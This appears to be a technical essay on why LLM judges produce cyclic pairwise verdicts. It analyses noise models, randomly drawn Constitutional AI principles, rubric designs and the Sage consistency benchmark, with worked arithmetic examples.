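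With three answers, the cyclic part of each margin is the sum of the margins around the loop divided by three. Suppose A beats B 70 per cent of the time, B beats C 80 per cent, and C beats A 60 per cent. The margins above 50 per cent are 20, 30 and 10 points, which add up to 60, so the cyclic part is 20 points for each pair.

| Pair | Margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +20 | 0 | +20 |
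| B over C | +30 | +10 | +20 |
| C over A | +10 | −10 | +20 |

In the ranking part, A and B are tied, 10 points above C. If some pairs are missing, there can be a third part for inconsistencies around longer loops that can't be divided into complete triples.

The authors of the method's application to housing and triage did not run the decomposition. They used a simpler measure from Kendall and Smith, the coefficient of consistency:

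ζ = 1 − T/Tₘₐₓ,

where T is the number of cyclic triples and Tₘₐₓ is the largest number possible. One can calculate T from each answer's number of wins. Every triple without a cycle has exactly one answer that beats the other two, and an answer with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples. Adding these up over all the answers and subtracting the sum from the total number of triples gives T.

Both measures show how cyclic the verdicts are, but neither identifies the cause, since random errors also produce cycles. Testing whether noise is enough to explain the verdicts requires comparing them with a noise model.

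*Can LLMs Rank?* attempts such a comparison with three small open-weight language models, which chose the household that should get housing first or the emergency patient to treat first from a pair. The noise model is a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced scores. Under this model, the share of cyclic triples falls in proportion to 1/n² as the number of cases n grows, because most cases are then far apart in the ranking. The language models' share stayed roughly constant, which the paper takes as evidence that their errors do not follow this pattern.

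That evidence is weak because the researchers varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets from the same data. On average, a random subset has the same share of cyclic triples as the full set, whatever produced the cycles, so the share would have stayed constant under the noise model too. The assumption of equal spacing is also doubtful, because many households or patients probably have similar needs. A better noise model would use the verdicts to estimate how close the cases are to each other.

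### A test for criterion conflict

To attribute cycles to conflicting criteria, one needs to show that they occur where the criteria predict them and more often than noise would produce them.

1. Collect at least three answers to each question. Ask the judge for an overall verdict on every pair, many times in each order and with several wordings of the prompt.
2. In separate prompts, ask it to score each answer on each criterion several times, and average the scores. This gives a consistent ranking for each criterion, which pairwise verdicts might not.
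3. Use half of the questions to estimate the judge's weights. On the other half, predict its verdicts from the criterion scores, first by criterion majority and then by a weighted sum.
4. Fit a noise model to the overall verdicts, simulate the same number of comparisons, and count the cycles.

A simple noise model gives each answer X a score s(X) and sets the probability that X beats Y when X comes first to

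σ(s(X) − s(Y) + b).

The function σ turns the sum into a probability, and b is the judge's preference for the first position. Nearly equal answers get similar scores, so the simulated judge has about as many close decisions as the real one. Since a judge may repeat the same mistake, the model should also include a random error for each pair that stays fixed when the comparison is repeated. These errors can produce stable cycles, but the criterion rankings shouldn't predict where those cycles occur or which way they go.

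The direction of the cycles helps identify criterion conflict, as it did in May's experiment on marriage partners. If most criteria favour A over B, most favour B over C and most favour C over A, criterion conflict should produce that cycle much more often than the reverse. Another test is to apply the Hodge decomposition to both the criteria's majority margins and the judge's verdicts, and check whether the cyclic parts match. This test also uses triples where the judge's tendency towards a cycle is too weak to reverse any verdict.

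With three equally weighted criteria, a good comparison group for majority cycles is the triples in which every pair also splits two to one but the majority preferences form a ranking, because the criteria are just as divided on each pair. A judge that follows the majority but errs on each pair 10 per cent of the time would produce cycles in 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73 per cent of triples with a majority cycle and in 9 per cent of the comparison group. A judge that adds up the scores instead should produce cycles at about the same rate in both groups, provided their total scores are equally close.

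Repeated verdicts also allow a check that doesn't require the criterion rankings, which is to average each win rate over both presentation orders and add the three rates around a cycle. If the judge has one ranking and is more likely than not to follow it in each comparison, its true win rates can't all be above one half. If it draws one criterion at random for each comparison, with fixed probabilities, the total can't exceed 2, by the same argument that limits support to two thirds. Independent slips would only lower that maximum.

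Three win rates reliably above two thirds therefore rule out a judge of that kind, but not one that follows the majority of its criteria in every comparison. A threshold, weights that vary between pairs, or a repeated mistake could produce equally high win rates. Only the criterion rankings can help distinguish these explanations.

A total below 2 doesn't show that the judge draws criteria at random. Suppose it follows the majority of criteria in 30 per cent of comparisons and picks the first answer in the rest. Averaged over both orders, each of the three win rates would be 65 per cent, for a total of 1.95. *Who Judges Matters* notes that balancing the order removes the effect of position but also weakens the preferences that remain.

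The check also needs many verdicts. With 20 per pair and win rates near 70 per cent, the total has a standard error of about 0.18, so a total of 2.1 is not reliably above 2. About 250 per pair would reduce the error to 0.05. Researchers should also find the cycles in one set of verdicts and measure the win rates in another, because measuring them in the verdicts used to select the cycles makes the win rates look too high.

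No published study appears to have run this full test on judges comparing answers, so the share of verdict cycles due to conflicting criteria is unknown. Chawla and colleagues compared repeated choices with a noise model but did not collect rankings by criterion. Gordienko and colleagues found majority cycles among measured metrics but had no judge's verdicts to compare them with.

Jahan and colleagues had more of the necessary data. They scored answers on nine criteria, including completeness, coherence and factuality, and used a simple formula based on the differences between scores to predict which answer people preferred. The formula was right 68 per cent of the time, about as often as the judges. But the researchers did not use the scores to predict the judges' own verdicts or cycles.

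Some methods for cleaning up training data assume that cycles come mostly from noise. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), for example, filters out verdicts that contribute to cycles. It acknowledges that judging by several criteria can produce genuine cycles, in which case the method may discard valid preferences. It suggests extending the method to look for the same rock-paper-scissors pattern across many samples, which would be easier to interpret with separate rankings for each criterion.

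## Judges that draw a principle for each comparison

Some judges compare answers using one principle drawn at random from a list. Their verdicts can form a cycle because different principles decide different pairs, even if every principle ranks the answers consistently and the judge always applies it correctly. How often this happens depends on whether the judge makes a new draw for each pair, keeps one draw for all the answers to a prompt, or combines several draws.

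### The random draw in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles in plain English and drew one at random for each comparison. Under one principle, the judge decides which response is less harmful by picking the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The method has five steps.

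1. The assistant writes two responses to a prompt that is meant to provoke harmful answers.
2. A program draws one of the 16 principles at random.
3. Another language model, acting as the judge, reads the conversation, the principle and the two responses, labelled (A) and (B).
4. The program takes the probabilities that the judge gives to replying (A) and (B), and rescales them to add up to 1. The label might then be 0.7 for the first response and 0.3 for the second.
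5. A reward model learns from these labels, together with human comparisons of helpfulness, and its scores become the reward for training the assistant.

Bai and colleagues report that drawing from 16 principles made the reward model notably more robust than using the same principle for every label, but this was a qualitative impression and they give no figures. They measured the effect of the number of principles only in an earlier stage of training, in which the assistant revised its own responses according to randomly drawn principles. Having more principles did not raise the revised responses' harmlessness scores.

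These labels can't contain a cycle, because a cycle needs three comparisons among answers to the same prompt, and the researchers generated only one comparison per prompt (182,831 in total for harmlessness). The procedure could produce cycles only if someone applied it to three or more answers to the same prompt, for example to rank several models. The reward model can't produce cycles either, because it gives each answer one score. Its training data omits the principle behind each label, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a score fitted to labels with this kind of hidden context ranks answers by their average chance of being preferred to the others.

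### A fresh draw for each pair

Suppose the list has three principles, which rank three answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. For each pair, the judge draws one principle and follows it. It then prefers A to B with probability 2/3, and likewise B to C and C to A. The draws are independent, so the probability of a verdict cycle is

(2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 8/27 + 1/27 = 1/3.

The first term is the probability of the cycle that a majority of the principles supports, and the second is the probability of the reverse cycle. A judge that tossed a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle only a quarter of the time.

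Now suppose two of the principles rank the answers A, B, C and the third ranks them C, B, A. There is no majority cycle, since most principles agree on the order A, B, C. But the judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C with a probability of only 2/3 each, so it produces a cycle with probability

(2/3)²(1/3) + (1/3)²(2/3) = 2/9,

or 22 per cent. These are sampling cycles, which occur only because different principles happened to decide different pairs.

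A single dissenting principle can produce cycles. If 15 of 16 principles rank the answers A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, a judge that draws a new principle for each comparison will produce a cycle 15/16 × 1/16, or about 5.9 per cent, of the time. The formula is the same as for random slips, because drawing the dissenting principle reverses the result, as a slip does. If the dissenting principle only swaps A and B, there are no cycles, because C loses both its comparisons whichever principle the judge draws.

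The rate of one third in the first example is the highest that fresh draws from a fixed list can produce, as long as each principle is transitive. Let a, b and c be the supports for A over B, B over C and C over A, and let s be their sum. The probability of a cycle is

abc + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) = 1 − s + (ab + bc + ca).

Every principle backs either one or two of the three wins, so s lies between 1 and 2. For a given s, the last bracket is largest when the three supports are equal, which makes it s²/3. The probability is therefore at most 1 − s + s²/3, which never exceeds 1/3 in this range. A judge of this kind that produced cycles on half of all triples would have to be doing something else as well, such as interpreting the same principle differently from pair to pair.

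Fresh draws also produce more cycles than a majority count when the principles rank the answers at random. With m such principles, the average probability of a cycle is

(1 − 1/m)/4.

If a judge draws a different principle for each of the three comparisons, its verdicts are no better than coin tosses, which form a cycle 25 per cent of the time. Drawing the same principle more than once lowers that rate. With three principles to draw from, the overall rate of cycles is 16.7 per cent, three times the 5.6 per cent for a majority of three random rankings. With 16 principles, it is 23.4 per cent.

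Real lists of principles probably produce far fewer cycles. Bai and colleagues say that many of the 16 principles they wrote for the revision stage are quite similar, and that several address harm in a general way. Principles this similar would lead the judge to the same choice for most pairs, so it would seldom matter which one it drew.

### A majority over several draws

The judge can draw several principles for each pair, with repeats allowed, and take the majority verdict. Let q be the probability that this verdict agrees with the majority of all the principles. In both examples, q is 2/3 with one draw and 20/27 (about 0.74) with three. The probability of a cycle is 1 − 3q(1 − q) in the first example and q(1 − q) in the second.

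| Draws per pair | A, B, C; B, C, A; C, A, B | A, B, C twice; C, B, A once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 22% |
| 3 | 42% | 19% |
| 9 | 63% | 12% |
| 31 | 92% | 3% |

As the number of draws grows, the cycle rate approaches 100 per cent where the majority preferences form a cycle and zero where cycles come only from sampling. A developer who adds draws to reduce noise may therefore see the cycle rate rise, and the extra cycles would reflect a real conflict in the list of principles.

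The rate of cycles can also rise at first when there is no majority cycle. Suppose 12 of 16 principles favour A over B, 12 favour B over C, and 9 favour A over C, so the majority order is A, B, C. The probability of a cycle is 28 per cent with one draw per pair, 30 per cent with three, 32 per cent with nine and 24 per cent with 31. The extra draws soon settle the first two pairs, but the verdict on A and C stays close to even for much longer. Comparing each pair once under each of the 16 principles would take fewer calls than 31 draws per pair and would give the exact majority, with no cycle.

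Putting the whole list in one prompt would take even less computation, but the results can differ from a majority vote. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had language models find principles that explained people's choices between answers, then used up to 30 of them to predict further choices. A model that read the whole list agreed with a majority vote over the same principles on only 73 per cent of pairs. Agreement rose to 78 per cent after the researchers filtered out weak principles and rewrote vague ones. The list didn't specify how to settle conflicts between principles, so the model had to use its own rule, and the cycle rates for majority voting don't carry over to this method.

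The vote in that experiment also allowed a principle to be "not applicable" to a pair. Such abstentions remove the usual limit on support, as they do under the threshold rule.

### An average of probabilities

The judge can average the probabilities it gives under each principle, instead of counting verdicts, and choose the answer whose average is above one half. If the judge is almost certain every time, the average is essentially the share of principles that favor each answer, and the result matches a majority vote. Less extreme probabilities can also show how much better one answer is under each principle.

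The answers about the wool jumper illustrate this if we treat the three criteria as principles. Suppose each mark of difference adds 1 to the log-odds that the judge prefers the answer with the higher mark. A lead of 1 mark then gives a probability of 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

| Pair | Helpfulness | Correctness | Concision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
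| B over C | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| C over A | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

All three averages are above one half, so the judge still produces a cycle. B's lead of 6 marks on correctness can't raise its average much more than a lead of 3 would, because no probability can exceed 1.

If each mark adds only 0.25, the average for A over B falls to 0.47, and the other two averages become 0.52. The cycle disappears, and the order is B, C, A, the same as the order by total marks. Probabilities close to one half change almost in proportion to the difference in marks, so averaging them is much like adding up the marks. This is Tversky's additive-difference model again, with a curve that is nearly straight around zero and flat at the ends.

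The way a developer processes the probabilities can therefore determine whether a cycle occurs. In one version of Constitutional AI, the judge reasoned before answering, which pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6, but this doesn't restore any information about the size of the differences. Nearly every label becomes 0.4 or 0.6, so the average over the principles is above 0.5 exactly when most of them favour the answer. In the version without reasoning, the original probabilities gave much better results than labels of 0 and 1. The researchers suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

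### One draw held for all the answers

If the judge draws one principle for a prompt and uses it for every pair of answers, its verdicts form a cycle only if it applies that principle inconsistently. But the result then depends on which principle it draws. With the first list of principles, answers A, B and C each come first a third of the time. With the second, C comes first a third of the time, although two of the three principles rank it last.

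Adding up results over many prompts can also bring the cycle back. If the answers of three models follow the first list's pattern on every prompt, each prompt has a consistent ranking. But over many prompts, model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each about two thirds of the time. A leaderboard based on these win rates would contain a cycle.

A draw held fixed across comparisons can include several principles. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) drew three for each prompt while training an assistant, and gave them to a reward model that scored each response separately. The draw depended partly on the prompt, with the principle about consistent reasoning coming up more often for reasoning questions. Responses scored under the same three principles can't form a cycle, because each has a single score.

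A pairwise judge that kept the same three principles for every pair and counted their verdicts could still produce a cycle. If it drew the three from the first list, with repeats allowed, it would produce a cycle exactly when it drew all three rankings, which would happen in 6 of 27 cases, or 22 per cent. That is about half the 42 per cent for a judge that makes three new draws for each pair. With the second list it would never produce a cycle.

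Sun and colleagues used another rule to prepare the reward model's training data. The judge compared two responses under each of several randomly drawn principles, and the principle with the largest difference between the responses set the label. Applied to three answers, this rule could cycle too. Suppose the scores under three principles were:

| | Principle 1 | Principle 2 | Principle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
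| Answer A | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Answer B | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Answer C | 7 | 5 | 8 |

A beats B by 3 on the first principle, B beats C by 3 on the second, and C beats A by 4 on the third. Each of these is the largest difference for its pair, so a judge that decides by the largest difference produces a cycle. A majority count gives a cycle in the opposite direction, because the option that wins by the largest difference scores lower on the other two principles. The direction of a cycle can therefore help show which rule a judge used.

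All this assumes that the judge applies each principle without error, but Gupta and Kumar found that judges can produce cycles even on a single criterion. The principles that Clifford and colleagues collected seem to have been hard to apply, since the same model agreed with itself on only about 81 per cent of its votes. If those disagreements came from independent errors, equally likely on every pair, the cycle rate for a principle held fixed would be half the disagreement rate, or about 10 per cent. Vague principles could therefore produce many cycles even if the judge did not draw principles at random.

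Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, found that the largest dialogue models they tested could learn harmless behaviour from a single general principle, although more detailed lists gave finer control over particular harms. With a single principle, the judge uses the same one for every comparison, so sampling can't cause cycles. But the more general the principle is, the more the judge has to decide which considerations matter in each pair, and those considerations can conflict within its reasoning.

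### Principles written for the answers

Newer judges often write their own principles after seeing the answers. The best-known example is DeepSeek-GRM, described in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It is trained to read a question and one or more answers, write principles suited to them, criticise each answer against those principles, and score it from 1 to 10. The process can run many times in parallel, with new principles and a new answer order each time. Each answer's final score is the sum of its scores across all runs.

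The principles affected the scores. In a preliminary experiment on a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o identified the better answer in 76.1 per cent of cases without principles, 75.9 per cent with principles it had written itself, and 77.8 per cent with only those principles that had led to correct scores. For the smaller Gemma-2-27B, the figures were 59.1, 64.0 and 68.0 per cent. Selecting principles this way requires knowing the right answer, so it can't be used on new questions. But the results show that the same judge can reach different verdicts with different principles, which is a precondition for sampling cycles.

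Repeated runs also raised the finished model's average result on four benchmark measures, from 67.9 with one run to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. Using another model, trained to discard poor runs, raised the 32-run result to 72.8. A comparable pairwise judge gained less from eight runs, improving by 0.6 points with a majority vote and 1.1 points when its votes were weighted by probability. These results measure accuracy, and a judge can become more accurate while its remaining errors still form cycles.

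When DeepSeek-GRM reads all the answers to a question together, its final scores can't form a cycle, because each answer has one total. If it reads them two at a time, it may score A on different principles when comparing it with B than when comparing it with C, which makes cycles possible. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested both formats on questions with several answers. For helpfulness, the model found the best answer 62.1 per cent of the time from pairs and 62.3 per cent from the full list, and for harmlessness the figures were 57.5 and 57.0. The benchmark's standard pairwise format compares the best answer with each of the others but never compares those others with each other, so it can't reveal a cycle.

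Work in 2026 tied principles even more closely to particular pairs of responses. *Beyond Length Scaling* has a model turn a judge's free-form reasoning about two responses into a list of principles, each with its own verdict. *CriterAlign*, which judges code, starts with broader criteria. If two answers tie on one of them, it writes up to two narrower criteria based on those answers.

The two-thirds limit on support does not apply when a judge draws a principle for each comparison instead of using a fixed list. A principle written for A and B might never be used on C, so it might not oppose any win in the cycle.

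In the jumper example, a judge comparing A with B might base a principle on the difference in presentation and write "prefer clear steps", which favours A. For B and C it might write "prefer a treatment the user can carry out at home", which favours B. For C and A it might write "prefer advice that will not shrink the wool", which favours C. Each principle is reasonable, and every principle written for a pair favours that pair's winner, but the three verdicts still form a cycle.

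More draws wouldn't remove the cycle, because the judge would be drawing from a different set of principles for each pair. If the three pairs' winners form a cycle, and 90 per cent of the principles the judge might write for each pair favour that pair's winner, the probability of a cycle is 73 per cent with one draw and 92 per cent with a majority of three. The cap of one third on that probability, which holds for fresh draws from a single set of principles, doesn't apply either.

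Pooling the principles written for all three pairs, and applying all of them to every pair, can help diagnose the cause of a cycle. The principle about shrinking the wool would then count against A when it is compared with B too. If the cycle disappears, it came from the choice of principles for each pair. If it remains, the pooled principles conflict as ordinary criteria do.

### Measuring cycles under drawn principles

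No published study appears to have counted cycles in the verdicts of a judge that draws its principles at random. Gupta and Kumar told their judges which criterion to use, and Jahan and colleagues asked which answer people would prefer, so their cycle rates are weak evidence of how often random draws produce cycles.

Existing methods for interpreting cycles could also misclassify a change of principle as noise. *Voting with the Graph* found cycles in up to 6.7 per cent of samples, and its noise model attributes them mainly to random error. A judge that drew a new principle for each pair could produce very similar data, even if it applied every principle perfectly. The closeness of the answers wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because random errors and disagreements between principles are both more likely when answers are closely matched.

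An experiment could compare all four procedures without making any random draws. With 16 principles and three answers per question, the researchers would ask the judge to compare every pair under every principle, in both orders, which takes 96 judgments per question. Putting the supports a, b and c into the formula above then gives the probability of a cycle under fresh draws. Counting the verdicts shows whether there is a majority cycle, and averaging the judge's probabilities shows whether averaging would produce a cycle. The verdicts under each principle show how often a held draw would fail. Since all four results would come from the same judgments, any difference between them would be due to the procedure alone.

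## Judges that follow a rubric

Whether a rubric prevents cycles depends on how the judge or the developer combines the criteria. Conflicts between criteria can cause a cycle when the judge compares two answers on each criterion and a program counts the wins, but not when the judge scores each answer on a fixed rubric and a program adds up the scores. Developers can also put the rubric in the prompt and ask only which answer is better overall, which leaves the judge to combine the criteria.

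| Design | What the judge does | Rule for combining criteria | Can conflicting criteria cause a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Scores each answer on each criterion | Total score, with fixed weights | No |
| Pass/fail checklist | Marks each answer pass or fail on each criterion | Number or total weight of passes | No |
| Criterion count | Names the better answer on each criterion | Number or total weight of wins | Yes |
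| Rubric in the prompt | Reads the rubric and two answers, then gives one verdict | The judge's own | Yes, if the judge's rule allows it |
| Rubric for each pair | Writes a rubric after seeing two answers, then gives one verdict | The judge's own, with criteria that can change | Yes |

A weighted sum or a checklist prevents cycles, whatever their cause, as long as each answer keeps the same scores in every comparison. Noise and position bias can also cause cycles in the other three designs.

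### Adding up the scores

With equal weights, the three answers about the wool jumper rank B, C, A. With weights of 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.3 for correctness and 0.2 for concision, A scores 7.0, B 7.1 and C 6.4, so the order is B, A, C. Some weights would put A first and others C, but no fixed weights can produce a cycle.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a weighted sum to train language models. Each training prompt has its own rubric, with items in categories such as "essential" and "optional". In one version of the method, a judge decides whether an answer meets each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items met:

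reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

Here c₁ is 1 if the answer meets the first item and 0 if it doesn't, and w₁ is that item's weight. All answers to a prompt share the same rubric and weights, so their rewards can't form a cycle.

In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single overall score. The judge may weigh the items differently for different answers, which could make the scores unfair. But each answer gets one number, so the rewards can't form a cycle here either.

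In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had a judge assess search results using a checklist of five yes/no questions. The questions ranged from whether a document's topic is related to the search query to whether the document covers the topic in depth. One of the scores they tested was the share of "yes" answers when the judge read the document several times.

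Each of the five questions is harder to pass than the one before, which should reduce conflicts between them. If every document that passes a hard question also passes all the easier ones, one question can never favour document X while another favours document Y. A rubric of this kind measures levels of a single quality, unlike one that scores separate qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and concision.

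A drawback is that many documents get the same five replies. Schmidt and colleagues therefore used a separate procedure to put the documents in order. The judge read them in groups of ten and gave each a score from −5 to +5. A program converted the differences within each group into probabilities of preferring one document to another, then fitted a single Bradley–Terry score θ for each document. The checklist only set the scale of these scores, through the formula

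probability of passing a criterion = σ(γ(τθ + α − β)).

In this formula, β is the difficulty of the criterion and γ is how sharply it separates good documents from bad ones. The numbers τ and α are the same for all documents in a search. Because γ and τ are positive, a document with a higher θ is more likely to pass each criterion. The checklist can therefore change how documents from different searches compare, but not their order within a search.

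Across searches, this calibration raised the correlation between the average score and human annotators' average grade from 0.54 to 0.80. The final order contains no cycles because each document has a single θ, not because of the checklist. Comparisons from different groups could still have been cyclic before the program fitted the scores.

### Counting the wins on each criterion

A judge that reports only which answer is better on each criterion can produce a cycle even if it uses the same rubric and weights for every comparison. For the jumper answers, counting these wins puts A over B, B over C and C over A, each by two criteria to one.

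This cycle appears more often than not even if the judge makes occasional mistakes. Suppose the judge picks the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time on each criterion, and its mistakes are independent. In each pair, the answer that should win the count still wins 83 per cent of the time, and the three results form a cycle 57 per cent of the time.

Clifford and colleagues combined verdicts this way when they took a majority vote over their list of principles. The same arithmetic applies to a rubric written by a developer.

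A small change in wording can turn a checklist into a criterion count. With the question "Is this advice safe for wool?", each answer passes or fails, and adding up the passes can't produce a cycle. The judge has to compare two answers if the question is "Which advice is safer for wool?", and three answers can have three different levels of safety. Adding up the wins from such comparisons can produce a cycle, even if both rubrics cover the same qualities.

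### A rubric in the prompt

Suppose the judge's prompt contains two of the answers about the jumper and the three criteria, which it describes as equally important. That description doesn't settle whether the judge should add up the sizes of the leads or count the leads, and the judge may not treat the criteria equally. The table shows the winner of each pair under four rules the judge might follow.

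| Judge's rule | A and B | B and C | C and A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the marks | B | B | C | B, C, A |
| Count the criteria | A | B | C | Cycle |
| Decide by correctness | B | B | C | B, C, A |
| Decide by helpfulness | A | B | A | A, B, C |

Adding and counting disagree only about A and B, so only that verdict can distinguish them. Even all three verdicts may not identify the rule, because deciding by correctness gives the same results as adding up the marks. The judge's explanation may not help much either. Pan and colleagues found that when a prompt didn't specify how to resolve conflicts, a frontier model often chose a winner without explaining how.

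*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested whether rubrics in prompts make judges more accurate. The researchers wrote a short rubric for each type of task and asked small Qwen 3 models to choose between two answers. The table gives the percentage of correct choices by the largest model tested, which has 4 billion parameters.

| Task | No rubric | Rubric | Reasoning, no rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
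| Ordinary chat | 95.1 | 93.2 | 96.1 |
| Difficult chat | 60.1 | 68.9 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 95.3 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning problems | 77.1 | 78.5 | 96.1 |

The rubric helped most on safety, where it specified what a correct refusal looks like and penalised refusals of harmless requests. A rubric this detailed probably leaves the judge with fewer conflicts to resolve. But it lowered the smallest model's accuracy on safety from 47.8 to 44.0 per cent; that model has 0.6 billion parameters. Each comparison in the test has only one good and one bad answer, so the test can't show whether the rubric affects cycles.

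### A rubric for each pair

Some judges write a rubric after reading the two answers. *RM-R1* (2025) trains judges to do this for chat questions. The judge writes a list of criteria with weights, compares both answers against the list, and names the better one. For reasoning problems, it works out its own solution, then uses that to evaluate the answers.

The weights apply to only one pair, so the judge can produce a cycle even if it follows every rubric exactly, although the method resembles a weighted sum. A judge that writes its own principles can also produce a cycle. Cycles should be less likely if the judge starts from a solution, provided it reaches the same solution each time.

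In *OpenRubrics* (2025), one model writes a rubric and another uses it to choose between two answers. The criteria stay the same if a developer reuses one rubric for every pair of answers to a question, but they may change if the developer requests a new rubric for each comparison.

How a model learns to write rubrics could also matter. The training rubrics in *OpenRubrics* come from contrasting a preferred answer with a rejected one, so each rubric probably emphasises the differences between those two answers and may omit a quality that matters for a third. In the jumper example, A's main fault is that it would shrink the wool, but a rubric based on B and C might not mention shrinking because neither of those answers would cause it.

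### The Sage benchmark

A judge that doesn't write down its criteria may also change them from pair to pair. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that this is a major cause of inconsistent verdicts. Their benchmark, Sage, tests the consistency of judges without human labels.

Sage has 650 questions, some from an existing test of reward models and others from real conversations with chatbots. Each question has two sets of six answers. The easy set comes from six models of very different ability, while the hard set comes entirely from Gemini-2.5-Flash. The judge compares all 15 pairs in a set in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts, and it may declare a tie.

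Feng and colleagues report two measures of inconsistency:

- Intra-pair instability is the share of the 15 pairs for which the verdicts in the two orders disagree.
- Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that one would have to change to make them all fit a ranking, which may include ties.

All thirteen judges in the main test were much less consistent on the hard set than on the easy one. The most consistent judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, went from an instability of 0.072 on the easy set to 0.250 on the hard set, and from 1.09 ranking violations per question to 4.08.

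Ranking violations include much more than cycles. If a judge prefers A when the pair is shown in one order and B when it is shown in the other, no ranking can match both verdicts, so at least one must change. The number of violations is therefore at least 15 times the instability. The next table uses the published averages for the hard set to separate these forced changes from the rest.

| Judge | Instability | Ranking violations | Forced by order disagreements | Remainder |
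|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.250 | 4.08 | 3.75 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.436 | 6.70 | 6.54 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.460 | 7.76 | 6.90 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.573 | 8.87 | 8.60 | 0.27 |
| Human annotators | 0.332 | 6.52 | 4.98 | 1.54 |

Across the thirteen judges and both sets of answers, order disagreements force between 89 and 99 per cent of the violations, so a judge's number of violations is a poor guide to how many cycles it produces. GPT-5-Chat has many more violations than Gemini-2.5-Pro but a smaller remainder of unforced ones.

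The remainder puts an upper limit on how many questions contain a cycle. If three order-stable verdicts form a cycle, at least one has to change in both orders, which adds 2 to the remainder for that question. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average remainder of 0.33 means that at most about one question in six contained such a cycle, and for GPT-5-Chat the limit is about one in twelve. The actual rates are probably lower, because inconsistent ties also add to the remainder.

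The human judges had the largest remainder. Twenty graduate students judged pairs of answers to a sample of 50 questions, and different students judged the two orders of each pair. Such a group can produce cycles even if every member is consistent, just as a judge can when it draws a new principle for each comparison.

### One rubric for every pair in Sage

To test their explanation, Feng and colleagues had a judge write a rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers to that question. On the hard set, this reduced instability by 16.1 per cent and ranking violations by 11.0 per cent. They conclude that judges normally have "situational preferences", meaning that a judge's criteria change when it sees different answers to the same question.

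The fall in ranking violations doesn't show that there were fewer cycles. Instability fell by a larger percentage, so the remainder must have grown unless it had been nearly a third of all violations at the start. In the main test, the remainder was no more than about 11 per cent of any judge's violations. If Gemini-2.5-Pro had improved by exactly these percentages, its forced violations would have fallen from 3.75 to 3.15, while its remainder would have risen from 0.33 to 0.48.

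A larger remainder doesn't prove that the rubric created cycles either. When a judge gives different verdicts on a pair depending on the order shown, a ranking can agree with whichever verdict fits the other pairs. If the rubric makes the judge give the same verdict in both orders, but that verdict conflicts with the other pairs, both verdicts have to change to fit a ranking. The rubric may therefore have exposed inconsistencies that order disagreements had hidden.

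The fall in instability is also weak evidence that criteria change from pair to pair. Instability compares two verdicts on the same pair, so a judge that used different criteria for different pairs, but always the same ones for a given pair, would have an instability of zero. The rubric must have made repeated verdicts on the same pair more consistent, perhaps by stopping the judge from choosing new criteria each time it read the answers.

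The rubric may have helped simply because it was more specific. Sage's standard prompt already lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria for the judge to consider, without weights. The trial therefore compared a general list of criteria with one written for the question.

A more direct test would compare using one rubric per question with using a new rubric for each pair of answers, keeping the same rubric when the order of the pair is swapped. Both kinds of rubric could be equally specific, so the main difference would be whether the criteria changed between pairs. If changing criteria cause cycles, the judge should produce more of them when each pair has its own rubric.

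### Checklists, reasoning and ties

Xu and colleagues also had a judge use one list of criteria for every comparison of responses to the same instruction, and they reported strict cycles separately from most other inconsistencies. They tested six prompts with GPT-4-Turbo on their set of three closely matched models. For the prompts with a checklist, GPT-4-Turbo first wrote yes/no questions about each instruction, usually two to eight.

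The table shows how many of the 805 AlpacaEval instructions had three order-stable verdicts and how many had inconsistent preferences, with and without the tie band from their main test.

| Prompt | All verdicts order-stable | Inconsistent, with tie band | Inconsistent, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning and checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
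| Reasoning, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning and checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

When the judge answered without reasoning first, the number of inconsistent cases was 68 without the checklist and 64 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The number of strict cycles stayed at 23. When the judge reasoned before answering, both counts were slightly higher with the checklist.

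The checklist could have prevented cycles if the judge had followed it exactly. Under the prompt, an answer was better the more requirements it met, and ranking answers by that count is transitive. But the judge never had to report which requirements each answer met, so it could have used another rule. It also had to name a winner when two answers met the same number of requirements.

Such ties were probably common, since the lists were short and the three models were about equally good. Xu and colleagues suggest that the checklists weren't detailed enough to capture small differences between answers. If all three answers met every requirement, the checklist would not have affected which one the judge preferred.

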